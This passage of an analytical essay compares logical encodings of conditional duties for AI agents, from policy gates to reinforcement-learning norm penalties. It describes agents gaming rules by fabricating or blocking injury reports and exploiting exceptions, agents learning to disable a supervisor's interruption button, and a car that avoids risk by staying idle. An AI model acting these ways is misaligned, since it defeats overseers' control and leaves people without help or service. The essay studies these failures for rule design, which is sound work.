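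The last row of the table matters if the company adds a second rule, "if the system misses an alert, it must phone the user". Let C be "the system phones the user". The first rule already implies O((A∧¬B)→C) for any C, as with the fine for late tax returns, so the second rule adds nothing when written this way, but it does when written as O(C/A∧¬B).

### Encoding the misreading

An engineer who misreads the rule as "ought A because B" could add OA to it. By K, the system then ought to alert a human even when nobody reports anything. Or the engineer could reverse the arrow and write O(B→A). The reversed rule lets the system ignore injury reports and forbids it from alerting a human about anything else, such as a fire.

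| What happens | O(A→B) | O(A→B) and OA | O(B→A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| report, alert | complies | complies | complies |
| report, no alert | violates | violates | complies (wrong) |
| no report, alert | complies | violates (wrong) | violates (wrong) |
| no report, no alert | complies | violates (wrong) | complies |

The simplest automated check tests whether all the rules can be true together. It misses both errors, because a world with a report and an alert satisfies every formula in the table. It would detect OA only if another rule implied O¬A, that reports ought not to happen, because OA and O¬A contradict each other under D.

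A better check is whether the system can comply in every situation that users might create. OA fails this check because nothing the system does is compliant when nobody reports an injury. The reversed conditional, O(B→A), passes unless the system has another duty to alert, since it can otherwise comply by never alerting anyone. Suppose the system must also alert a human if a user reports a fire. If a user reports a fire but nobody reports an injury, the system must both send an alert and not send one.

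The fire rule and the reversed rule don't contradict each other as formulas, but the facts make it impossible to obey both. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) distinguishes such conflicts from contradictions. In one of its examples, drivers must pay £3 at the parking meter, the law later forbids paying in cash, and one meter accepts only cash. Drivers can obey both rules everywhere else. Robaldo and Pozzato want software to detect such conflicts and notify the legislators, but a test for logical consistency alone can't detect them.

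The most reliable way to check a formula is to run it on labelled examples, such as the four rows of the table. A formula with either error will fail immediately. Someone has to decide which rows are violations, but they don't need to know any logic to do this.

### Systems that compare outcomes

Some researchers use a conditional "ought" close to O(B/A). In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) describe the duties of self-driving cars in a logic by the philosopher John Horty. The logic represents the future as a tree in which each path, called a history, has a value. One action dominates another if it is better whatever the other agents do, and an agent ought to bring about B if every undominated action guarantees B. An "ought" given A is based only on the histories in which A holds. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that this differs from a plain implication from A to an ordinary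 "ought", which is still based on all histories.

The injury rule shows the difference. Suppose the system must choose whether to send an alert before it knows whether a user will report an injury, and the histories have these made-up values:

| | A user reports an injury | No user reports an injury |
|---|---|---|
| The system alerts a human | 5 | 8 |
| The system alerts nobody | 0 | 10 |

Alerting is better if there is a report and worse if there isn't, so neither action dominates the other, and the system has no ordinary duty to alert. In a history with a report, A is true and OB is false, so A→OB is false. But O(B/A) is true because it compares only the values in the first column. Once the report has arrived, only that column is left, so both formulas are true.

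Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. They use the two-place form for only some of the conditional rules, such as a permission that lets a car drive assertively given that it wants to change lanes. They write the rule against reckless cut-ins with wide scope: the car ought to see to it that if it cuts in, it doesn't do so recklessly.

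The rule that right of way is "given, not taken" was harder for them to formalize. Their first version is equivalent to O(A→B), where A is "the car proceeds" and B is "all the other cars yield". But if the car is skidding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, they prove that it ought to make all the other cars yield, which they call unreasonable. They replace the rule with "if the car hasn't been granted right of way, it doesn't proceed". By contraposition, this is equivalent to "if the car proceeds, it has been granted right of way", so the same proof shows that the skidding car ought to see to it that it is granted right of way.

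For injury reports, we want the inference they object to. If A is settled, B is the only way to comply with O(A→B). The inference is sensible when B is an alert the system can send, but not when B is something other drivers have to do.

Parent and Benzmüller put O(B/A) itself into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs and helps find them). They chose not to use standard deontic logic because earlier work had covered it and because of Chisholm's puzzle. Their translation turns statements about duties into ordinary higher-order logic, so general-purpose provers can work on them. They used it to confirm that certain properties of the ranking of worlds make certain laws valid, but have not yet confirmed the converse.

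An engineer could use the same tool to test a proposed law before building it into a system. If the law were "O(B/A) implies OA", the prover would need only O(A/A) to derive that everything is obligatory, so it should reveal the mistake quickly. It wouldn't detect a typo of O(A/B) for O(B/A) in the injury rule, since both formulas are consistent.

### Systems that fire rules

Other systems treat a conditional duty as an instruction to derive a conclusion. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a module that supervises a program trained to play Pac-Man. In the "vegan" version of the game, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Before each move, the module passes the positions in the maze to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules can defeat weaker ones. The module then removes the forbidden moves, and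 the trained program chooses the best remaining one.

A rule in this logic has an effect only if its whole antecedent holds. Otherwise the prover discards it, so a rule about injury reports would yield nothing on a day without reports. An antecedent can also contain a duty. For example, if a scared ghost is within reach to the north and Pac-Man ought not to eat it, then he ought not to go north. The engineer writes each step from one duty to another as a separate rule, so doesn't need a general law such as K.

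If every available move breaks some rule, the module picks the "lesser evil". It scores each move by the number of rules applied minus the number defeated. All rules count equally, so breaking one important rule scores better than breaking two trivial ones.

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give the rules weights, and their agent chooses the action whose violations have the lowest total weight. They reject A→OB as a conditional duty because it is true whenever A is false. In their logic, "B is obligatory given A" is a basic statement that the designer chooses whether to include. Together with A, it yields OB. The logic has no obligations of compound statements, so O(A→B) can't be written in it.

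"Doxastic" means "about beliefs", and the condition of a duty can be a belief, such as "the system believes that a user is injured", rather than a fact. If the injury rule's condition is the report itself, and a report ends up in a folder that the system doesn't read, the system has a duty to alert a human but doesn't know it. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore define one optimal choice relative to the agent's beliefs and another relative to the facts, and they prove that the two coincide under certain conditions.

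Their logic has weaker safeguards than it may seem. We can't derive "B is obligatory given A and C" from "B is obligatory given A". But when A and C are both true, A is true, so B is obligatory anyway. If the system has a duty to make a phone call that would set off a bomb, the designer has to add a weightier norm against making the call. An act can also be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, so a consistency check won't reveal the conflict. It appears only as a violation that the agent can't avoid.

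*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) addresses how long a triggered duty lasts. In its example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again, which lasts until something explicitly ends it. If B were simply "the system alerts a human", a system built this way would still have a duty to alert a human after missing the deadline. But in the paper, an agent's own actions trigger its duties, whereas an injury report comes from a user.

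### Norms as constraints

In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) express obligations in answer set programming (ASP). A solver takes a program and returns answer sets, each describing a possible state of affairs. A denial is a line in the program that rules out certain combinations. Gupta and colleagues translate both O(A→B) and A→OB into the same denial, which rules out A without B. The program therefore doesn't distinguish the two formulas, although Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas differ, because A→OB concerns whether A is true in the current world and O(A→B) concerns whether A is true in the accessible ones.

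Denials only check answer sets and can't derive anything. If the program contains a report and has no way to add an alert, it has no answer set. If we allow the solver to assume an alert, it returns an answer set with both the report and the alert. So the denial leads to an alert, but only when the solver may assume one.

Deontic detachment normally derives OB from OA and O(A→B), but Gupta and colleagues write the second premise as A→OB. Suppose that injured workers ought to report their injuries, and that if a worker reports one, the system ought to alert someone. If a worker doesn't report, the narrow-scope conditional gives the system no duty to alert anyone. But their version of the principle does, because the worker ought to have reported.

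Adding their version to standard deontic logic would make it impossible to violate any duty:

1. OA (premise)
2. ¬A (premise)
3. A→O¬A (from 2 by the truth table)
4. O¬A (from 1 and 3 by the principle as they state it)
5. ¬O¬A (from 1 by D)

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so OA would imply A. The usual version doesn't have this problem, because O(A→¬A) doesn't follow from ¬A.

Within Gupta and colleagues' programs, the unusual version is correct, because the two conditionals are the same denial. But, as just derived, OA becomes a denial that rules out every answer set without A, so a program that contains an unfulfilled duty has no answer set. To allow for violations, they let a violation switch the duty off. In Chisholm's story, the duty to go is removed when the man doesn't go, and the solver then finds that he doesn't tell his neighbours he is coming.

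So a missed alert would also remove the duty that the system had violated. A careful programmer can record the violation. In the paper's longer example, about a borrowed car, the program has a statement for "failed to return the car", and another rule uses it as a condition. The injury system could likewise record "missed an alert" and use that record to trigger a phone call to the user.

### Translating written policies for language-model agents

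Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, and since 2025 many researchers have used language models to translate these policies into formulas or code. The translations contain several kinds of conditional.

*PolicyKG* (2026) uses narrow scope, translating "students must register before classes begin" as "for every x, if x is a student, then it is obligatory that x registers before classes". *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) works with a policy language by Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo. The language lets duties hold under given conditions and runs as an answer set program. According to the paper, this language, unlike deontic logic, doesn't assume that an act is forbidden whenever it isn't permitted.

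Other projects do without "ought" and use ordinary logical rules:

- *QuadSentinel* (2025) has a language model turn a policy book into true-or-false statements and rules about them, which experts can review.
- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates policies into Datalog, a language of if-then rules for databases.
- *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) translates questions and answers based on policy documents into SMT-LIB, the input language of many automated solvers.
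- *VIGIL* (2026) adds conditions on the order and history of events, and a solver checks them against the record of what the agent has done.

*Sapien* (2026) describes policies written as patterns for permitted sequences of tool calls, rather than as lists of conditionals. A tool call is a request by the agent to run an outside program. The engine allows a call only if the sequence so far, including that call, is the beginning of a permitted one.

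#### Refusing is easier than requiring

Many of these systems act as gates that allow or refuse each call an agent proposes. A gate can enforce the reversed rule O(B→A), "alert a human only if a user has reported an injury", by refusing all other alerts. It can't enforce the intended rule O(A→B), "if a user has reported an injury, alert a human", in the same way, because when the agent fails to send an alert, there is no call to refuse.

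An engineer can work around this by having the gate refuse every call except the alert while an injury report is waiting. The agent then has to send the alert before it can do anything else, but the gate can't prevent it from doing nothing. Sapien's permitted sequences have the same limitation, since an agent that stops early has still carried out the beginning of a permitted sequence.

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue that Rego and Cedar, two widely used policy languages, can permit or prohibit actions but have no construct for obligations. Their prototype, AgenticRei, attaches duties to permissions. For example, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of information security. AgenticRei adds the duty to the result the agent receives, sets a deadline and alerts someone else if the agent misses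 it.

This rule has a trigger and a way to handle violations, and the injury rule needs both. The agent still decides whether to send the notification, so enforcement depends mostly on the deadline and the escalation. In the paper's example, an action by the agent triggers the duty. For the injury rule, that action could be opening the report.

#### Errors in translation

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* warns that a language model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misrepresent a condition, and that its translation has no formal guarantee. The paper proposes checking first that every requirement has at least one formal rule, and second that the source text justifies every formal rule. The reversed injury rule could pass the first check because that sentence has a rule. The second check would catch the error only if the reviewer noticed the direction of the arrow.

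In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted such errors. Their program uses a language model to turn a policy into rules that block a tool either *while* a condition holds or *until* one holds. They tested it on policies for an airline and a shop.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the model proposed, over five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rules with structural defects | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Rules left after repairs and merging duplicates | 10 | 5 |

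The shop's policy requires agents to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could have got past this step. The program found the error by checking whether a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy its condition. This is a simple version of checking whether the system can always comply, but it covers only one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other's tools.

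Using a more capable model didn't remove the need for checks. Its translation of the airline policy required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run, although the airline had no authentication tool.

An error in translating a telecom policy was closer to the misreading. The policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, which we can write as O(send→overdue). The translated rule forbade sending a request while a bill was overdue, which is O(send→not overdue). The structural checks didn't detect the error because the rule could run. The two formulas are also consistent with each other, since an agent that never sends requests complies with both.

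Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations in which an agent without the gate had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. The same condition applied to a second tool, which restores a customer's phone line, but would have refused none of its 44 calls. They therefore recommend repairing a rule separately for each tool. Replaying conversations produces labelled examples with little effort, though a successful conversation can still contain a violation that nobody noticed.

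In tests where attackers hid instructions in the data that an agent read, a few rules had conditions that were never true, because they checked for information that the tool they were meant to block didn't take. The gate therefore let everything through. Repairing one such rule on a set of workplace-messaging tasks reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none. But the repaired rule refused too much, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

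### When a plain implication is enough

To find violations in a finished record, a program can check A→B against the record and flag every case where it is false. The program doesn't need O for this, because all four encodings of the injury rule are violated exactly when there is a report and no alert within ten minutes. The rule does need the deadline, because without it the system might still send the alert later, so a record would never show a violation.

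Simple rules are also fast. Yu and colleagues' gate takes microseconds per decision and doesn't call a language model. They also tested their own version of a rival design, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each important action. This version lengthened the conversations by 74% on average. AgenticRei's richer rules take under ten milliseconds in preliminary measurements, still fast enough for most purposes.

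Simple rules are also easier to check. Yu and colleagues' structural tests need only the rule, a list of the tools and two small tables. In VIGIL, a solver compares the rules with the record and can identify the events that caused a violation. A ranking of possible worlds would first have to be written, and it is much harder for a company to inspect.

In Yu and colleagues' own evaluation, such rules prevented most violations. The share of the agent's important actions that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. On a looser reading of the airline's rule about asking customers for confirmation, the share without the gate was 36.8%. With the gate, the agent also took fewer important actions for the airline, 116 instead of 353.

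A plain implication is not enough when the system has to plan around a duty or handle a violation. A→B doesn't distinguish a system that misses an alert and then phones the user from one that misses it and does nothing. The injury rule seems best written as a triggered rule with a deadline and a follow-up duty, with A→B as a separate check on the records.

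## Agents that avoid or create the condition of a rule

So far, users have determined whether the condition of the injury rule holds, by reporting an injury or not. But a customer-service system may be able to add entries to its own report queue, or to refuse a user's form. It can then influence whether A is true, so it matters in practice that O(A→B) doesn't require A.

A system can go wrong without misreading a formula. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that makes its total reward as high as possible. If creating or preventing reports raises that total, the program will tend to learn to do so, whatever the engineer meant by the rule.

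### Rewards and penalties for the injury rule

Suppose the system loses 0.5 points for alerting a human, 0.2 for fabricating a report, and 0.1 for blocking a real report. The table uses these numbers to compare two ways of training the system.

| What happens | Each fulfilled duty earns 1 | Each violation costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A user reports an injury, the system alerts a human | 0.5 | −0.5 |
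| A user reports an injury, the system ignores it | 0 | −1 |
| A user tries to report an injury, the system blocks the report | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Nobody reports anything, the system does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody reports anything, the system fabricates a report and alerts a human | 0.3 | −0.7 |

If fulfilled duties earn points, the system is rewarded for A∧B, which it can't get without A. Fabricating a report and answering it nets 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 points, and the system can repeat this any number of times. It then acts as if reports were required for the sake of alerts, as the misreading "ought A because B" implies.

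If a system loses points for violations and gains none for fulfilling duties, it would lose 0.7 points by fabricating a report, so it has no reason to fabricate one. But when a user tries to report an injury, the system loses 0.1 points by blocking the report and 0.5 by answering it. Blocking keeps A false, so the system satisfies the rule vacuously and nobody helps the injured user.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this. The penalty has to exceed 0.5 to make answering a report better than ignoring it, but the agent loses less by blocking a report than by answering it, whatever the penalty is.

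The size of the reward does matter. If a fulfilled duty earned 0.6, answering a real report would net 0.1, while blocking or fabricating one would lose 0.1. Any reward between 0.5 and 0.7 gives the right behaviour here. This range is only as wide as the disutility of fabricating a report. The engineer would have to know the disutility of each action, and no reward would work if the system found a way to fabricate reports without any.

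### Rewarding the conditional itself

We could also reward the system whenever A→B is true, for example by checking the rule every ten minutes and giving 1 point each time it holds. A period without reports then scores 1, a period with a blocked report 0.9, one with an answered report 0.5 and one with an ignored report 0. Each score is the figure from the penalty scheme plus 1, so both schemes favour the same behaviour if the number of periods is fixed. But if the system can keep itself running for longer, it gets another point for every additional quiet period.

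The restraining bolt, a technique that Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives rewards of this kind. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), by two researchers who later modified the technique, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A self-driving car that earns a reward whenever this conditional is true also earns it when there are no pedestrians, so it may learn to prolong its trip instead of reaching its destination.

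In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, worked out a case in which no size of reward gives the right behaviour. A merchant in a simple computer game earns 50 points for collecting a piece of wood or ore, and 100 for unloading it at the market. The rule is that if he is at a tree, he must not take wood. He gets a bonus for every step in which he doesn't break the rule, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Starting in an area where bandits attack him, he has three policies to choose from:

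| Policy | Steps | Steps with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| collect only ore and sell it | 10 | 10 |
| collect ore and wood and sell both | 10 | 9 |
| stay among the bandits until he can take no more damage, then lose 50 points | 15 | 15 |

The bonus has to be above 103.14 to make leaving the wood better than taking it, but below 59.99 to make going to the market better than staying with the bandits. No bonus meets both conditions, and Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason in their experiments.

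If the bonus is replaced with a penalty for taking wood, the same calculation has a solution. The penalty must still exceed 103.14, but it has no upper limit because staying with the bandits now earns nothing and loses 50 points.

### Penalising violations

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the technique. A *normative* restraining bolt describes how an agent can violate each norm and subtracts points when it does. The agent violates O(B/A) if at some point A is true and B is false. They took the idea from Alan Anderson's definition of obligation in terms of sanctions.

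Each norm has its own penalty, which lets the bolt handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, the merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5, and had to give up his goods if bandits attacked him there, with a penalty of 120. The map forced him through one dangerous area, where he gave up his goods. He then avoided a second one, although he could have collected more resources there. The program resets its record after each violation, so entering the second area would have brought another penalty of 5.

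Penalties remove the incentive to fabricate a report, because answering it earns nothing. They also remove the incentive to keep running just to collect rewards for compliance. But they leave the incentive to block reports, since a blocked report never leads to a violation.

Exceptions to a rule create a similar problem. The bolt represents an exception with a second formula that cancels the penalty. For example, the merchant loses 100 points for taking wood but gets them back if he had none before. After training, he took wood exactly once. If he dropped his wood, he could take more without a net penalty from the bolt. The game happens to penalise dropping goods outside the market, but the bolt adds no penalty for doing so.

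#### The 2025 and 2026 extensions

Neufeld and colleagues originally chose the penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective. According to AIhub, the designer can now rank the norms, and an algorithm computes how large the penalties must be to enforce the ranking. The designer can also switch norms on and off. If the norms don't conflict, an agent that learns optimal behaviour provably minimises violations over time.

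This guarantee doesn't prevent blocking, because a system that blocks every injury report has no violations, just like one that answers every report. If both options are available, blocking takes less work.

The computation also needs too much memory for large environments. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore searched for suitable penalties by training many agents, this time with neural networks. They tested two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, on Pac-Man. The agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game without rules and fewer than 0.01 with a penalty for eating ghosts. Since each ghost is worth 200 points, their average score fell from about 1,490 to below 870.

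A harder test combined this ban with a conflicting and more important duty to eat a ghost before the score reached 100. The PPO agents violated this duty in under 4% of games. The DQN agents violated it in about 41% of games but ate only 0.09 ghosts per game on average, so in about half of their games they must have complied with both norms by neither eating a ghost nor reaching 100 points. They also won only 18% of their games. The published figures don't show whether they had learned to stay below 100 or lost early.

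Neufeld and colleagues also warn against ranking norms too strictly. Suppose avoiding collisions outranks everything else for a self-driving car. Every trip carries some risk, so the best policy is to stay in the garage and ignore the user's requests. They therefore score policies so that a large improvement on a less important norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a more important one.

### Did the rule ever apply?

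An agent can satisfy a conditional rule in every test without ever meeting the rule's condition. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. In its main example, an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, while obeying the rule "if act, then eventually reset". This means that if the agent visits a square called "act", it must later visit one called "reset".

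Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act". Both earn the same reward and satisfy the rule, but we learn only from the first whether the agent would reset.

Bacchiani tells the paths apart by asking whether each would still satisfy the specification if resetting were impossible. Only the path that avoids "act" would, so the duty to reset made no difference on that path. The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its successful runs in which the duty made no difference. It is 1 if the policy never visits "act" in those runs, and 0 if it always visits "act" and then resets.

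Bacchiani trained agents with three kinds of reward, 50 times each, and compared each agent's vacuity score with the average of equally successful agents:

| Reward | Average difference in vacuity score |
|---|---|
| for the task only | −0.073 (no clear difference) |
| once at the end, for satisfying the specification | +0.237 |
| as above, plus intermediate rewards for progress towards satisfying it | −0.165 |

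Bacchiani proves that the two rewards based on the specification have the same best policies, so the difference between them comes from which of several equally good policies training finds.

Other environments gave different results. In a taxi game, the driver had to return to a particular location after a maintenance warning. Every trained agent avoided the warning, so their behaviour didn't show whether they would have returned after one. Bacchiani counts this as a case where the environment determines what agents do, but the agents may have had another option that none of them learned. In a water-tank controller, switching between modes was unavoidable, so agents trained on the specification had to follow the rules about switching.

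#### Testing what a rule contributed

Bacchiani proves that weakening a rule, training again and comparing the agents can fail to show whether the rule influenced training. If a policy is certain to satisfy the original specification, it is also certain to satisfy the weaker one, so it is optimal for both. Any difference between the agents may then be due to chance.

To see how common such problems are, he examined 173 published specifications, which contain 4,526 places where one could weaken a formula. Only 631 of these, or 14%, passed his basic checks. In most of the others, weakening one part gave the same formula as weakening a different part. He didn't train agents on these specifications, so the figures don't show how often agents avoid the condition of a rule.

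A better test compares two mutually exclusive goals. Bacchiani trained one group of agents to visit "act" and another to avoid it, and the two groups' behaviour differed clearly. So a specification can influence training, but we need a suitable comparison to measure that influence.

Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the condition to occur, which seems right. For the injury rule, the company could send the system test reports and see whether it alerts someone. He also recommends preferring, or retraining towards, policies that exercise the rule. This is riskier, because an injury system rewarded for exercising its rule could learn to fabricate reports. The company has a reason to create a test report, much as someone in Frick's example has a reason to make a promise that will prove her trustworthy. But the company's reason is that it will learn how the system responds, which doesn't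 give the system a reason to send reports to itself.

### Creating an exception

An agent can also escape a duty by creating an exception to it. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases in which an agent follows the formal rules but exploits loopholes to get around their purpose.

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives an example from Pac-Man. The agent must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. The exception was meant as a last resort, but eating ghosts earns points, so the agent benefits from walking up to orange ghosts and eating them. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway,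 wasn't avoiding the norm.

Creating an exception is the opposite of triggering a duty. Suppose the injury rule has an exception E, "the line to the human is down". The rule is then O((A∧¬E)→B).

| What the system does | Effect on A∧¬E | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fabricates a report while the line works | makes it true | it has to alert a human |
| cuts the line after a real report | makes it false | it no longer has to alert a human |

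An agent rewarded for fulfilled duties can gain by fabricating reports, which give it more duties to fulfill. If it is instead penalized for violations, it can gain by cutting the line to escape the duty, provided this loses fewer points than the 0.5 deducted for an alert.

#### Alcaraz's definition and remedies

The thesis defines norm avoidance more narrowly. It applies when an exception suspends a norm and the agent then does what the norm would otherwise have forbidden. There are two possible excuses:

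- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent can't reach its goal while complying with the norm.
- The agent caused the exception while pursuing a goal in a fully compliant way, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal without causing the exception.

The wording seems to require both excuses, but one is enough in the thesis's examples. An agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have.

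Alcaraz proposes three methods, each of which compares actions by a list of criteria and uses later criteria only to break ties. All of them first minimise violations:

- *Lex* then avoids exploiting exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and finally maximises reward.
- *Lex-C* adds two criteria before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and complying with norms even when an exception suspends them.
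- *Lex-O* is like Lex-C but lets the agent use an exception that it caused while pursuing another goal in a compliant way.

He tested these methods on six small examples, together with an agent that only maximises reward.

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only route, so it may use the pavement | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
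| The same, but there is a longer route | take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| A system may buy extra electricity if it uses less than its optimal amount from a shared pool | don't use less just to be allowed to buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but it uses less because it shares with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed if it is late | don't wait for extra passengers and then speed | no | yes | yes | yes |
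| The same, but it waits at a busy stop to serve more people | wait, then make up the time without speeding | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Alcaraz built the examples from the features in his definition and decided himself which behaviour was right. He acknowledges that people who disagree about sharing electricity may prefer Lex-C. All six examples are also fully predictable, while in a realistic environment the agent might have to accept some risk of entering a forbidden state. He leaves open what to do about two agents that create exceptions for each other.

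These methods could stop the injury system from cutting the line, since the system would be responsible for the exception. They wouldn't stop it from blocking a report, because in that case the rule's condition is false and no exception suspends the rule. Blocking a report fits the broader description of norm avoidance, since the system defeats the rule's purpose without violating the rule, but the thesis's formal definition doesn't cover it.

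### A duty not to interfere

The simplest remedy for blocking is a second rule that forbids the system from fabricating or blocking reports. Suppose the system loses 1 point for each violation of the injury rule and q points for interference. It then loses 0.1 + q points in total if it blocks a report and 0.5 points if it answers it, so answering is better if q is greater than 0.4.

This assumes someone always detects the interference. If q is 1 but the company detects only some of the blocked reports, it has to detect more than 40% of them. Checking A→B against the system's log won't help, because a blocked report may never appear there. The company could instead keep a separate record of every form users submit, where the system can't change it.

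The company could also change the condition from "the system receives a report" to "a user submits a report". If the system then blocked a submitted report, it would violate the injury rule, because the condition would still be true. But the system might still be able to hide the form from users, so the company would need another rule against that.

Let A be "there is a report". Plain O can't express the duty not to interfere with whether A is true. OA would require reports, and O¬A would forbid them even if users wrote them. We need an operator that mentions the agent, such as "sees to it that". The rule would then forbid the system to see to it either that there is a report or that there is none.

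Even this is too broad, because the system should be allowed to prevent injuries. If it warns users about a loose cable, fewer will trip, so there will be fewer reports. The rule should forbid the system from suppressing injured users' reports, but allow it to reduce injuries and make reporting easier.

Bacchiani tested a rule against interference in a game called Safe Interruptibility, where a supervisor can interrupt the agent on its way to a goal and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. When he rewarded agents only for the task, 47 out of 50 learned to press the button. He then trained agents with two kinds of reward based on a specification that required them to reach the goal without pressing it. With either kind, all 50 agents learned not to press the button. They satisfied the whole specification only half the time, which is the most the game allows.

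This shows that an explicit ban can work, at least in a small game where the program can always detect a press. Bacchiani didn't test agents given only a conditional rule, such as "if the supervisor interrupts you, stop". That rule alone wouldn't forbid pressing the button, because pressing it would make the rule's condition false.

### When avoiding the condition is right

Avoiding the condition of a rule is often a good way to comply. Someone who can't be at the station at noon shouldn't promise to be there. The merchant who avoids the second dangerous area also avoids the duty to give up his goods to bandits, as the designers intended, since another norm forbids him to enter. Using an exception can be right too. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits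 them to turn right if it is safe. A driver who waits until it is safe and then turns isn't abusing the exception.

O(A→B) doesn't distinguish these cases from blocking an injury report. We have to look at what the condition is and who should control it.

| Condition | Making it false | Making it true |
|---|---|---|
| you promise to meet someone | fine | fine, if you have some other reason to promise |
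| the merchant is in a dangerous area | right | wrong, if he can avoid it |
| a user is injured | right, for example by removing hazards | wrong |
| the system receives an injury report | wrong, if a user is injured | wrong, if the system invents the report |

You may choose whether to make a promise. An injury is bad whoever causes it, so the system should help prevent it. But the injured user may decide whether to report an injury, and the company needs the report to learn that someone needs help.

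The car that stays in the garage is harder to classify. Under the rule "if the car drives, its brakes must work", staying there is the right way to comply when the brakes are broken. If the brakes work and the user needs a lift, staying there still complies, but the car fails to serve its purpose. To prevent this, the designer must add a separate duty to take users where they ask to go, with an exception for broken brakes, and ensure that the car cannot escape that duty by damaging its own brakes.
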